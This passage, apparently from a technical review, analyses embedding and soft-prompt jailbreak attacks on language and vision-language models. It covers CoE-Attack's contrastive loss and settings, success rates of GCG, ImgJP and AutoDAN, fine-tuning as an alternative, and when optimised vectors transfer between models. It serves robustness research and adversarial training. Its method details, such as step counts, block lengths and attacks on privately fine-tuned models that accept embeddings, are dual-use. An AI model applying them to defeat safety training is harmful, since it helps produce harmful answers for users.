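Yin and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1. In the first example above, with log-probabilities of −20 and −15, the target loss contributes 20 and the contrastive loss contributes about 0.5. In the second, with −12 and −15, they contribute 12 and 0.005.

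The target loss dominates the gradients too. With the opening at −20 and the refusal at −15, the combined loss pushes the opening up with a strength of 1.099 and the refusal down with a strength of 0.099, a ratio of about 11 to 1. With the opening at −12 and the refusal still at −15, the ratio is about 212 to 1. At this weight, the contrastive term is the smaller part of the attack, even though the attack is named after it. It mainly adds some pressure against the refusal while the model still prefers to refuse.

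A contrastive loss alone would have a different weakness, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. It would be almost zero if the opening had a log-probability of −50 and the refusal −60. The model would then be much more likely to produce the opening than the refusal, but would almost certainly produce neither. The target loss prevents this because it would still be 50 for that opening.

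Yin and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. On MiniGPT-4-13B and InstructBLIP-13B, two VLMs from 2023, they tracked the probabilities of both responses during the 40 steps of an attack. Early in training, the combined loss quickly made the affirmative openings more probable, while the contrastive loss alone did not. Later, models trained with only the contrastive loss gave both responses low probabilities and often produced garbled text. These later results also reflect changes to the model's weights, so the early ones are better evidence about the attack itself.

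Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences favours shorter ones, because every additional token lowers a sentence's probability. Suppose an opening has 12 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5 each, and a refusal has 30 tokens with an average of −0.8. The opening's total is −18 and the refusal's is −24, so the contrastive loss is only about 0.002. But the refusal's tokens are more probable on average, and the model may well start with the refusal's first word. Yin and colleagues ask GPT-4 Turbo to keep the refusals short, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

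The contrastive loss also includes only one refusal per request. A model can refuse in many ways, and making one refusal less probable may not affect the others. The varied wording should help, since the refusals change every round, but each round uses only four.

### The settings of the attack

With both terms in place, CoE-Attack computes the gradient of $L_{adv}$ with respect to the two blocks and updates them together:

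$$P_m^h = P_{m-1}^h - \epsilon\, \nabla_{P^h} L_{adv}, \qquad P_m^t = P_{m-1}^t - \epsilon\, \nabla_{P^t} L_{adv}$$

The model stays frozen during optimisation. The gradients for the prefix and suffix come from the same loss, so each block of vectors adapts to the other. For example, if the prefix already makes a refusal unlikely, changing the suffix to do the same lowers the loss only slightly.

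Yin and colleagues use blocks of $K = 8$ vectors, a learning rate $\epsilon$ of 0.001 and 40 steps. They describe the update as gradient descent and do not mention taking the sign, so it resembles the ordinary version that Schwinn and colleagues found less stable. The learning rate equals Schwinn and colleagues' step size, but the two aren't equivalent, because a learning rate multiplies the gradient and how far each number moves therefore depends on how steep the loss is.

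In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two blocks contain 81,920 adjustable numbers in total. Each step computes the probability of two responses to each of four requests, so the attack evaluates eight sequences per step and 320 overall. The standard GCG run described earlier evaluates 256,000 altered suffixes. This comparison somewhat overstates CoE-Attack's advantage, because its sequences also need a backward pass and its result has to work for only one round of training. But the difference is still large enough to explain why repeating the attack in every round is practical.

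Yin and colleagues tested other block lengths and values of the weight $\lambda$ on MiniGPT-4-13B. For each value, they trained a model and measured how often ImgJP, the image attack by Niu and colleagues, succeeded against it. They tried block lengths of 2, 8, 32 and 64. Longer blocks produced more robust models up to a point, but 64 vectors did worse. They suggest that so many vectors make training harder, and chose eight as a compromise between robustness and computation. For $\lambda$, they tried values from 0.001 to 10. Robustness improved as the weight increased to 0.1 but changed little beyond that, and the success rates at 0.1 and 10 were only two percentage points apart.

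The settings chosen in these tests were the ones that produced the best defence. The best settings for breaking a fixed model could be different, especially the number of steps. In training, 40 steps may be enough because another attack follows in the next round, but an attacker who wants one answer from one model has no reason to stop at 40.

### The cost compared with an image

Yin and colleagues compared the two blocks with two alternatives that keep an image in the input. The first replaces the block before the request with a real image and optimises the image's pixels together with the block after the request. The second, latent adversarial training (LAT), adds perturbations to the image and text vectors at the input and at four deeper layers of the language model. They adapted LAT from work on text-only models.

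| Method | LLaVA-7B, seconds per round | LLaVA-13B, seconds per round | LLaVA-13B, GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of vectors | 20.73 | 38.70 | 57,475 MB |
| Perturbed inner layers (LAT) | 55.74 | 192.39 | 64,158 MB |
| Optimised image and rear block | 84.42 | 263.56 | 66,092 MB |

On the larger model, the image version takes 6.8 times as long as the version with two blocks, and LAT takes 5.0 times as long. Yin and colleagues train each model for 250 rounds, which at these speeds takes 2.7 hours with two blocks, 13.4 hours with LAT and 18.3 hours with an image. They say a complete run of their method takes around four hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. That is somewhat longer than the 2.7 hours expected from these speeds, but still far shorter than the alternatives.

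The saving in memory is much smaller, at 13% compared with the image version. It would not by itself justify leaving out the image.

Yin and colleagues' method optimises 16 vectors, eight before the request and eight after it. Excluding the request and the surrounding template, the image version has 584 positions, 576 for the image and eight after the request. They explain the speed of their method by comparing the image's 576 vectors with their "8 tokens", which leaves out the eight after the request in both versions.

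With 40 more positions for the request and template, as in the earlier estimate, the ratio is about 11. The measured time falls by less than that. One likely reason is that each round also updates the model, partly on four ordinary questions with images, which take just as long in every version. LAT perturbs vectors inside the language model instead of pixels, but it still has to process the image's 576 positions through the layers and is still five times slower, so the vision encoder accounts for only part of the image version's extra time.

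Yin and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Its abstract describes the same contrastive attack on token embeddings, and the only visible change is that it refers to tests on "multiple" models instead of six. A third-party summary of the conference paper gives the same losses and the same three timings for the 13B model. The method and its running time therefore appear to be unchanged, but the summary gives different average success rates for the attacks.

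### How well can eight vectors represent an image?

The saving is useful only if the front block is a reasonable substitute for an adversarial image. Importantly, both can vary continuously. Yin and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial training for language models relied too much on perturbations made from discrete text, which left the models vulnerable to stronger attacks such as noisy images. A block of free vectors at least exposes the model to inputs that no text could produce.

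With 576 free vectors, the argument for a substitute would be very strong. An attacker could copy the vectors of any image exactly, so the best attack with free vectors would be at least as good as the best attack with an image. A model that resisted every possible block of that length would also resist every image. (Real training can't establish this, since it never tries every block.)

The guarantee doesn't hold with only eight vectors, because they can't reproduce 576 different ones, and an image attack might benefit from the number of positions the image occupies. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, an image attacker can also adjust about eight times as many numbers as the front block holds. But the encoder restricts what those pixels can achieve. It combines information from different parts of the image, so a change to one patch can affect many of the 576 vectors, and the attacker can't set any of them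 independently. A free vector can be set to points in the embedding space that no image can reach, so neither attack can produce every input that the other can.

Another difference is that CoE-Attack starts from word embeddings, which Neo and colleagues found are usually much smaller in magnitude than image vectors. Yin and colleagues do not report where the front block ends up after 40 steps. CoE-Attack may find weaknesses close to ordinary words that no image would trigger, and miss some in the region that image vectors occupy.

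Yin and colleagues tested whether free vectors can substitute for an optimised image by attacking each model from their training-time comparison with ImgJP, using 100 harmful requests. On LLaVA-7B, the attack succeeded on 6% of requests after training with free vectors, 5% after training with an optimised image, and 10% after LAT. On LLaVA-13B, the rates were 0%, 0% and 3%. By this measure, training with free vectors protected the models about as well as training with an image, in a fraction of the time.

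The result on LLaVA-13B is weaker evidence than it looks. When Yin and colleagues left out the front block in a separate test, ImgJP still succeeded on only 1% of requests against that model, compared with 23% against InstructBLIP-13B. Evidently almost any version of the training makes LLaVA-13B resistant to this attack, so it is a poor test of whether free vectors are as good as an image. InstructBLIP-13B would have been a better test, since the front block clearly matters there. The result on LLaVA-7B is more informative, but a difference of one request in 100 is too small to favour either method.

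Free vectors would be a poor model of an image in a VLM that uses vector quantization, which replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this design and argues that gradient-based attacks through images are possible partly because visual representations are continuous. With quantization, images can produce only a limited set of representations, and small changes to the pixels may have no effect. A free block has no such restriction, so training against it would prepare the model for many inputs that no image could create. But an attacker with white-box access could still create them by writing vectors directly into the language model, skipping the quantization step.

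## How often do embedding attacks succeed, compared with text suffixes?

Yin and colleagues built CoE-Attack to train models, and their main results table does not include it. The table gives the success rates of six other attacks, so it shows how vulnerable ordinary VLMs are to text suffixes and adversarial images, but not to freely optimised vectors. Better evidence on embedding attacks comes from text-only models. Schwinn and colleagues got past these models' refusals for nearly every request, although they allowed themselves many attempts at each one.

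In principle, an embedding attack should do at least as well as a text suffix of the same length. A 20-token suffix reaches the model as 20 vectors, and an attacker who can choose any 20 vectors could choose those, so the lowest possible loss with free vectors is never higher than with tokens. In practice, the optimiser may not find the best vectors, and a low loss only means that the affirmative opening is probable. The argument also doesn't apply when the lengths differ, as they do between CoE-Attack's eight vectors and a 32-token suffix.

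### Suffixes and images against undefended VLMs

Yin and colleagues tested six VLMs from 2023 without any added defence. For GCG, they optimised one 32-token suffix for 500 steps on 25 requests from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests, and then tried it on 100 others. For ImgJP, they optimised one image for 100 steps, also on 25 requests, and let the pixels take any value. AutoDAN instead produced a separate prompt for each of its 100 requests. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers.

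| Model | GCG | ImgJP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 67% | 65% | 94% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 66% | 40% | 86% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 52% | 85% | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62% | 75% | 89% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 64% | 59% | 76% |
| Average | 59% | 64% | 81% |

ImgJP's average success rate is five points higher than GCG's, but ImgJP did better on only three of the six models. On InstructBLIP, it trailed GCG by 26 points on the smaller version and led by 33 on the larger one. With 100 requests, a success rate near 60% also has a margin of error of about ten points. The table is weak evidence that either attack is stronger in general.

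AutoDAN's average is much higher, but AutoDAN could adapt its prompt to each request, while GCG's suffix was tested on 100 requests that weren't used to optimise it. Making a new GCG suffix for each request would have been a fairer comparison, but it would have taken far more computation.

Some attacks in the table need no gradients. FigStep puts the harmful request in an image as text and prompts the model to respond to it. It succeeded on 35% of 50 requests, about as often as the Visual Adversarial Attack, which succeeded on 36% of 40 requests after 5,000 steps of optimisation. The two attacks used different requests, so these rates aren't directly comparable either. Still, an attacker without the weights could already get past these models fairly often.

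The table has no row for plain requests, so some of the successes may be requests that a model would have answered without an attack. The averages are also uncertain, because a third-party summary of the version that Yin and colleagues published at CVPR 2026 gives lower ones. It lists 34% for GCG, 51% for ImgJP and 67% for AutoDAN, which leaves the three attacks in the same order.

### Embedding attacks on text-only models

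Schwinn and colleagues tested four models from 2023: Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Two of them are used in VLMs in the table. MiniGPT-4-7B contains Llama-2-7B, and LLaVA-1.5-7B contains a fine-tuned version of the same Vicuna model, so an embedding attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B is an attack on a fine-tuned Vicuna. Learning to process images may have changed how readily Vicuna refuses, but it is unlikely to have made the model robust to such an attack.

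When Schwinn and colleagues optimised a separate block of vectors for each request, the cumulative success rate was 100% on all four models, except that blocks of a single vector reached 99.4% on Vicuna. One vector, with 4,096 adjustable numbers, was therefore enough for almost any request if the attacker could try several versions of it.

They also measured success at the first affirmative response, by taking the first version of the block that made the model produce the target opening and checking that answer for stock refusal phrases. On Llama 2, the rate was only 68.5%. Since every request succeeded eventually, many of the failures were probably answers in which the model first agreed and then refused. On the other models, the rate was only slightly below the cumulative rate. Longer blocks helped on Llama 2 but made little difference elsewhere.

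The most comparable GCG result on Llama 2 is a 56% success rate, for suffixes made for a single request. Schwinn and colleagues took this figure from Zou and colleagues' paper rather than running GCG themselves. They used the same refusal-phrase search as Zou and colleagues, which makes the comparison more reasonable, but the two groups differed in when they stopped the attack and which answer they checked.

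GCG has also done better than 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests, so optimising for several requests at once evidently helped. The embedding attack's 12.5-point lead is therefore weak evidence of how much the free vectors contributed. On Vicuna, GCG with individual suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests, so an embedding attack could hardly do better.

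Comparing rates across papers is even riskier when the judges differ. GCG's universal suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on only 43% with MiniGPT-4-7B in Yin and colleagues' test. For Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rates were 98% and 62%. Some of the difference may come from the models, but GPT-4 Turbo is also a stricter judge than a search for refusal phrases. Comparing Schwinn and colleagues' 100% directly with Yin and colleagues' 59% would therefore greatly exaggerate the advantage of embedding attacks.

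### Why repeated attempts raise the success rate

Schwinn and colleagues' regular checks during the optimisation gave them about 20 attempts at each request. Suppose every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
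|---|---|
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a block of vectors changes only a little in ten steps. If one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too, so the real increase is smaller than in the table. But the calculation shows that a cumulative success rate near 100% is compatible with a modest success rate per attempt.

Mistakes by the judge accumulate in the same way. If a phrase search wrongly counted 2% of harmless answers as successes, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one false success for about a third of the requests. Schwinn and colleagues' fluency measurements make it unlikely that most of their successes were gibberish, but measuring a cumulative rate still requires a more accurate judge than measuring a single-attempt rate.

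Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* that GCG usually gets only one attempt, with the final suffix. They instead tried 250 suffixes from each GCG run on the target model and counted a success if any of them worked. This can only raise GCG's success rate. A fair comparison with an embedding attack would have to give both attacks the same number of attempts, or perhaps the same amount of computation.

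The cumulative success rate is a suitable measure of the threat from an attacker who keeps trying, but the single-attempt rate is better for comparing two search methods because an attack can't raise it simply by producing more candidates.

### One block of vectors for many requests

Schwinn and colleagues also optimised universal attacks on half of their requests and tested them on the other half. The cumulative success rate on the held-out half was close to 100% for all four models, so the attack vectors do more than fit the wording of particular requests.

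For some block lengths, Schwinn and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 and Llama Guard succeeded more often when they optimised it on only a quarter of the requests. The larger test set contained all of the smaller one, so easier requests can explain only part of the increase. They suspect the smaller training set helped because it meant fewer optimisation steps. This would fit their finding that the last version of a universal block did worse on new requests than earlier versions.

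On Vicuna, the success rate of universal attacks fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors increased, even though Schwinn and colleagues tested the attacks on the same requests they had used to optimise them. A longer block of vectors can always reach a loss at least as low as a shorter one, so the decline must have come from the search or from low losses that didn't produce successful answers. GCG's universal suffix succeeded on 98% of new requests with a Vicuna model of the same size. The experiments differ too much to show that GCG is better on Vicuna, but they do show that free vectors don't guarantee a higher success rate.

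On Mistral, only individual attacks scored with the cumulative measure exceeded a 98.1% success rate. The same requests failed each time, which suggests that those requests were harder to attack rather than that the optimisation had bad luck.

In the Harry Potter test, Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal attack on a quarter of their questions. It recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, close to their best result on the questions used for optimisation. When they combined embedding attacks with repeated random sampling, the cumulative rate rose to 38.2%, higher than the original model's score with one attempt per question.

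They found a similar effect on TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget invented facts. They taught Llama 2 the facts, then used two standard methods to make it forget some of them. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct one. Answers to ordinary questions scored 0.28 after one method and 0.26 after the other, while every embedding attack scored at least 0.49. Universal attacks scored up to 0.52 on new questions. The number of vectors made little difference, unlike with Harry Potter.

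### Newer models and smaller changes

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* reports success rates for embedding attacks on text-only models from three years. Unlike Schwinn and colleagues' attack, which adds a block of vectors, this one changes the vectors of the request itself and limits how far each number can move. The requests come from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing jailbreaks.

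| Gradient steps | Llama-2-7B (2023) | Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | Qwen3-4B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 24.5% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 31.0% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 41.4% | 59.9% | 32.4% |
| 10 | 49.3% | 72.1% | 35.6% |

The 49.3% success rate on Llama 2 is consistent with Schwinn and colleagues' 100%, because they used up to 200 steps, tried many versions of the block and did not limit the size of the changes. On Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate was still rising between five and ten steps, so a longer attack would probably have succeeded more often. The figures are best read as results from a short attack with limited changes. An attacker with the weights has no reason to limit the number of steps or the size of the changes.

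Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, was the most resistant of the three models, but the 2024 model was more vulnerable than Llama 2, which is from 2023. The models also differ in size, and Llama 2 comes from a different developer. Three models are too few to show whether newer ones resist embedding attacks better, but the attacks still worked on Qwen3-4B.

The paper mainly aims to make attacks faster, and its results show why the success rate isn't always the best measure. On Qwen3-4B, replacing the gradient with a prediction reduced the success rate of a one-step attack from 12.6% to 6.8%, but it produced about 12 times as many altered inputs per second, so about six times as many attacks succeeded per second. This could be useful in adversarial training, where developers need many attacks and can discard the failures, but less useful to someone who wants an answer to one particular request. Taking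 more steps didn't help, since ten steps with predicted gradients succeeded on only 3.9% of requests.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Depth Charge* that jailbreaks tend to become more effective the deeper they reach into a model. Their attack on open models changes the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. On versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen and DeepSeek, they report a success rate 14% higher than that of the best existing methods, including attacks on prompts and embeddings.

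This is some evidence that embedding attacks are not the strongest option for an attacker with white-box access. But when Wu and colleagues claim that "embedding-level" attacks outperform prompts, they include methods that alter the model's hidden states after the input layer, as well as optimised input vectors like those Schwinn and colleagues used. Their claim therefore doesn't establish how those vectors compare with GCG.

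### How long a successful attack takes

Embedding attacks have a clearer advantage in speed than in success rate. Schwinn and colleagues' individual attacks needed nine iterations on average to get an affirmative response, which they describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable discrete attacks.

A full GCG run evaluates 256,000 suffixes. Dividing that by nine gives about 28,000, close to their estimate. The true ratio is probably smaller, though still very large, because a GCG run can succeed well before its last step and each step of an embedding attack also needs a backward pass. An affirmative response is also only the beginning of a successful answer, as the 68.5% on Llama 2 shows.

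Beyer and colleagues report that their embedding attacks took about five seconds per request on an H100, a data-centre GPU, when they processed several requests together. Six other attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, took a combined 1,731 seconds, or almost 29 minutes. The embedding attack was about 350 times as fast as all six together. The paper doesn't compare it with GCG alone, but that ratio must be smaller because GCG took only part of the combined time.

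### Would fine-tuning be easier?

An attacker with the weights could instead fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and it would then comply without any special input. If fine-tuning were just as quick, an embedding attack would add little to the risk from releasing the weights.

Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with an embedding attack on Llama 2. They fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights on top of a compressed model. The training data came from Anthropic's published collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers. For the embedding attack, they optimised a universal block on 130 harmful requests. They then tested both methods on 390 other requests.

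Fine-tuning succeeded 88.8% of the time after 50 iterations. The embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 iterations and 93.6% after 90, and it used significantly less memory.

The embedding attack succeeded on 93.6% of requests and fine-tuning on 88.8%, a small practical difference of about 19 requests out of 390. The attack reached its rate after 90 iterations, compared with 50 for fine-tuning. Both methods are quick and produce something reusable, either a block of vectors from the attack or a new set of weights from fine-tuning.

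The objection is therefore largely right about malicious users, but it is less convincing when a developer wants to know what a model has learned. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a harmful answer may draw on the new training data, whereas an embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged. For the Harry Potter questions, Schwinn and colleagues also made sure the target openings did not reveal the answers, so a correct answer was good evidence that the model still contained the information.

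### Predicting the success of other attacks

Developers could also use an embedding attack, which takes seconds, to decide which models need more work if its success rate predicted how well models resist slower attacks. Beyer, Schwinn and colleagues tested this idea on 33 open text-only models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters.

Beyer and colleagues first estimated each model's vulnerability with six attacks that produce ordinary text, including GCG, AutoDAN, a method that trains a model to write GCG-like suffixes, and a collection of jailbreak prompts written by people. Together, the attacks produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, for a total of more than seven million attempts across all the models. The researchers counted a request as broken if any of its prompts worked, and required two separate classifiers to agree that the answer was harmful.

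They then compared these results with three quick tests: an embedding attack; prefilling, which starts the model's answer with an affirmative opening and lets the model continue; and the simplest, direct prompting, which sends the harmful request unchanged.

Beyer and colleagues measured both the linear and the rank correlation between the quick test and the full test. Linear correlation is high if the two tests' results lie close to a straight line, so that one rate can be estimated from the other. Rank correlation is high if both tests put the models in nearly the same order, even if the rates are very different.

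Embedding attacks were better than direct prompting for estimating the rates. The paper's abstract gives a linear correlation of 0.87, evidently for embedding attacks, since direct prompting gave a poor linear fit. Most models answered fewer than 5% of the direct requests, including many models that the six attacks jailbroke fairly often.

Direct prompting was best at ranking models from different families, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Embedding attacks and prefilling scored 0.90 and 0.79, presumably in that order, because Beyer and colleagues conclude that prefilling was generally the worst of the three. Direct prompting also ranked different versions of Llama-3-8B at least as well as the other tests did. A developer who only wants to find the most robust of several models may therefore not need an embedding attack.

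With fewer than 50 requests, however, embedding attacks ranked the models better than text suffixes did. Suppose a fairly robust model answers 1% of harmful requests under a text-suffix attack. With 20 requests, it has an 82% chance of answering none, so it looks the same as a model that never answers. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 5%. Embedding attacks succeed more often, so a small sample is enough to show differences between models.

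An embedding attack is a useful proxy only if it fails on some requests. Schwinn and colleagues' individual attacks had a cumulative success rate of about 100% on all four models, so that measure could not distinguish Llama 2 from Vicuna, although Llama 2 was much harder to break with GCG. Avoiding this problem means limiting the attack or scoring fewer attempts. Beyer and colleagues' test also had more variation because it included models that developers had trained to resist attacks.

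Many of the 33 models are versions of the same few base models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so they provide less evidence than 33 independent models would. Beyer and colleagues say that the results need further tests on larger models and other attacks. They also used no images. The success of an embedding attack might predict how well a text suffix works on a VLM's language model, but an adversarial image must pass through the vision encoder, and a model could be much more vulnerable to images than to suffixes, or the reverse. On InstructBLIP-13B, for example, GCG succeeded on 52% of requests and ImgJP on 85% in Yin and colleagues' tests.

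## Do embedding attacks transfer to other models?

The vectors from a successful embedding attack often do not fit into another model. LLaVA-1.5-13B takes input vectors of 5,120 numbers and LLaVA-1.5-7B takes vectors of 4,096, so vectors optimised on one are the wrong length for the other. A text suffix avoids this problem because each model converts text into vectors of the length it needs. An attacker could convert the optimised vectors into text, but this may stop the attack from working.

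Transfer is also less useful for embedding attacks than for text or image attacks, because few models with private weights accept vectors as input. One exception would be a server that runs a private version of a public model with vLLM's embedding feature switched on.

### Why equal width is not enough

Even when two models use vectors of the same width, the numbers in those vectors can mean different things. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, demonstrate this with two simple networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. The first network computes

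$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the network's representation of the input $x$, a list of $H$ numbers, and $w$ is a list of weights that turns the representation into a single output. The second network transforms the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts the weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

The two changes cancel out, since $\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x) = w^{T}QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$.

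An attack on the input, such as a GCG suffix, replaces $x$ with $x + \delta$. The networks agree on every input, including $x + \delta$, so the attack has exactly the same effect on both.

An attack on the representation adds $\delta$ to $\phi(x)$ instead. This changes the first network's output by $w^{T}\delta$. Adding the same $\delta$ to the second network's representation changes its output by $\tilde{w}^{T}\delta = w^{T}Q\delta$. The two effects are equal for every possible $\delta$ only if

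$$w^{T}Q = w^{T}$$

Most invertible matrices don't satisfy this condition. (A particular $\delta$ could have the same effect on both networks by luck, since that only requires $w^{T}Q\delta = w^{T}\delta$.)

For example, suppose $H = 2$, $w = (3, 4)$, and the attacker adds $\delta = (0.6, 0.8)$. The first network's output rises by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. If $Q$ is a rotation by 90 degrees, the second network's weights are $(4, -3)$, and its output changes by $4 \times 0.6 - 3 \times 0.8 = 0$. The attack has no effect on the second network, even though both networks give the same output for every ordinary input.

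Something similar could happen in a language model. If a developer rotated every row of the embedding matrix and changed the later weights to undo the rotation, the model would answer every text prompt as before, and a GCG suffix would work as well as it did on the original. But an attacker's free vector doesn't come from the embedding matrix, so the later weights would undo a rotation that was never applied to it, and the model would effectively receive a different vector.

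### How much of an attack survives a random rotation

Gupta's team also calculated how much of the effect carries over on average if $Q$ is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Suppose the attacker can add a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. The best choice against the first network points in the same direction as $w$:

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

This raises the first network's output by $\varepsilon\|w\|$ and changes the second's by $\varepsilon\, w^{T}Qw/\|w\|$. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the transfer ratio:

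$$R = \frac{w^{T}Qw}{\|w\|^{2}} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version, $Qw$. A ratio of 1 means that the attack works equally well on both networks, and a negative ratio means that it pushes the second network's output the wrong way.

After a random rotation, $Qw$ is equally likely to point in any direction. $R$ therefore behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in $H$ dimensions. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, and none of the coordinates is special, so the average of $R^{2}$ is $1/H$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which makes the average of $R$ zero. When $H$ is large, $R$ is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, and its average size is

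$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, $\sqrt{H} = 64$, so the average size is $0.798/64 \approx 0.012$. An attack would typically keep about 1.2% of its strength, and half the time that 1.2% would push in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues describe the effect as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is true of the chance of strong transfer, but the average effect falls much more slowly. Making the vectors four times as wide only halves it. The exponential bound they prove is

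$$\Pr(|R| \geq t) \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^{2}}{2}\right)$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of keeping at least 10% of the attack's strength, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

These numbers apply to an idealised case. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as the paper acknowledges, and a language model passes its input vectors through many non-linear layers. The calculation also limits the length of $\delta$, whereas Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on the length of their vectors. In the simple network, an attacker could make up for a ratio of 1.2% with a vector 80 times as long, if it happened to push in the right direction.

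An attacker who knew $Q$ could restore the full effect by adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ instead of $\delta$ to the second network's representation. Two real models might be similar enough that an attacker could estimate such a conversion from the embeddings of words they share. But this requires the second model's embeddings, and anyone who has its complete weights can optimise a new attack.

### Vectors moved between language models

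Gupta and colleagues tested the argument on eight text-only models released between 2023 and 2025. They sorted the models into three groups by width, so that each group could exchange vectors:

| Width | Models |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B |
| 4,096 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model |
| 5,120 | Llama-2-13B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Nemo |

They optimised a universal prefix of 80 vectors on one model, ten times as many as in CoE-Attack's front block. They then placed it before new harmful requests to the other models in the group, repeating each attack five times. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how much they helped with the request. The prefixes mostly failed to raise the other models' scores.

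The attack was unstable, and some prefixes worked poorly even on the model they came from. Those runs provide little evidence about transfer. But prefixes that worked on their own model also failed on the others, so instability doesn't fully explain the lack of transfer.

A bigger weakness is that Gupta's team did not test a text attack on the same eight models. They compare their results with the GCG suffixes that Zou and colleagues transferred to GPT-4 and other commercial models, but text attacks also vary widely in how well they transfer. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) reports that GCG suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 30% of requests with GPT-3.5, 8% with Vicuna-7B, 2% with Llama-3-8B, and none with Llama-2-13B or GPT-4. On most of those models, a text suffix would have appeared to transfer little better than a soft prompt that failed.

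A smaller experiment with image classifiers compares the two kinds of attack more fairly. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture on the same images, changing only the random seed. They optimised perturbations to make the networks mistake one class of image for another. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on networks they hadn't been optimised for. Perturbations to an internal layer's activations worked much less well on other networks, and optimising against up to seven networks at once did not help. The networks had evidently learned to behave similarly but with incompatible internal representations.

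Perturbations at the first internal layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks had diverged less by that point. An embedding attack also acts at the start of a language model, but this probably doesn't help it transfer much, because each language model learns its own embedding matrix, whereas image classifiers all share the same pixel space.

### Transfer between relatives

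Soft prompts did transfer between models with a common origin. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters separately on three ordinary datasets, saving a copy every 200 steps up to 800. Including the original, they had 13 models. Soft prompts optimised on one of them consistently worked on others, often as well as on the model they came from, even when the two models had been fine-tuned on different datasets.

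The similarity of the models' internal vectors helps to explain the difference. The team ran 100 text samples through the models and compared the vectors that each pair of models produced for the same sample. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned relatives and below 0.05 for the independently developed models.

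The other measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the samples are arranged relative to one another. Related pairs scored above 0.99, but so did some independent pairs, while others scored as low as about 0.4. Rotation doesn't change CKA, because it preserves the distances and angles between samples. A pair with high CKA and a cosine similarity near zero therefore looks much like the two networks in the mathematical argument, which have similar arrangements in different coordinates.

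That reading needs some caution because the paper's formula omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector. Without it, a large component common to all the samples can push the score towards 1 even if the rest of the arrangement differs. Still, the cosine similarities clearly separate the model pairs where attacks transferred from those where they did not.

*SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar case, in which adversarial embeddings optimised on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 96 of 100 harmful requests when moved to the original Llama-7B, the model Vicuna was fine-tuned from. The paper attributes this to the models' common safeguards. But the original Llama was not trained to refuse, so it may have answered many of the requests without the attack. Across all its tests, which also included Llama 2, the paper describes transfer between models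 as small.

Transfer between related models makes the vLLM exception more realistic. If a company fine-tunes a public model, keeps the new weights private, and lets customers send embeddings, a customer could optimise vectors on the public model and have a good chance of success on the private one. If the company rotated the private model's embedding space, as in the earlier example, those vectors would probably stop working. Rotation would not protect a model with public weights, because an attacker could optimise against the rotated version directly.

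Vectors optimised on Vicuna-7B may well also work on the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B, which contains a fine-tuned version of Vicuna. However, the fine-tuning in the Llama experiment was short, and learning to process images may change a model more.

### Text suffixes moved between VLMs

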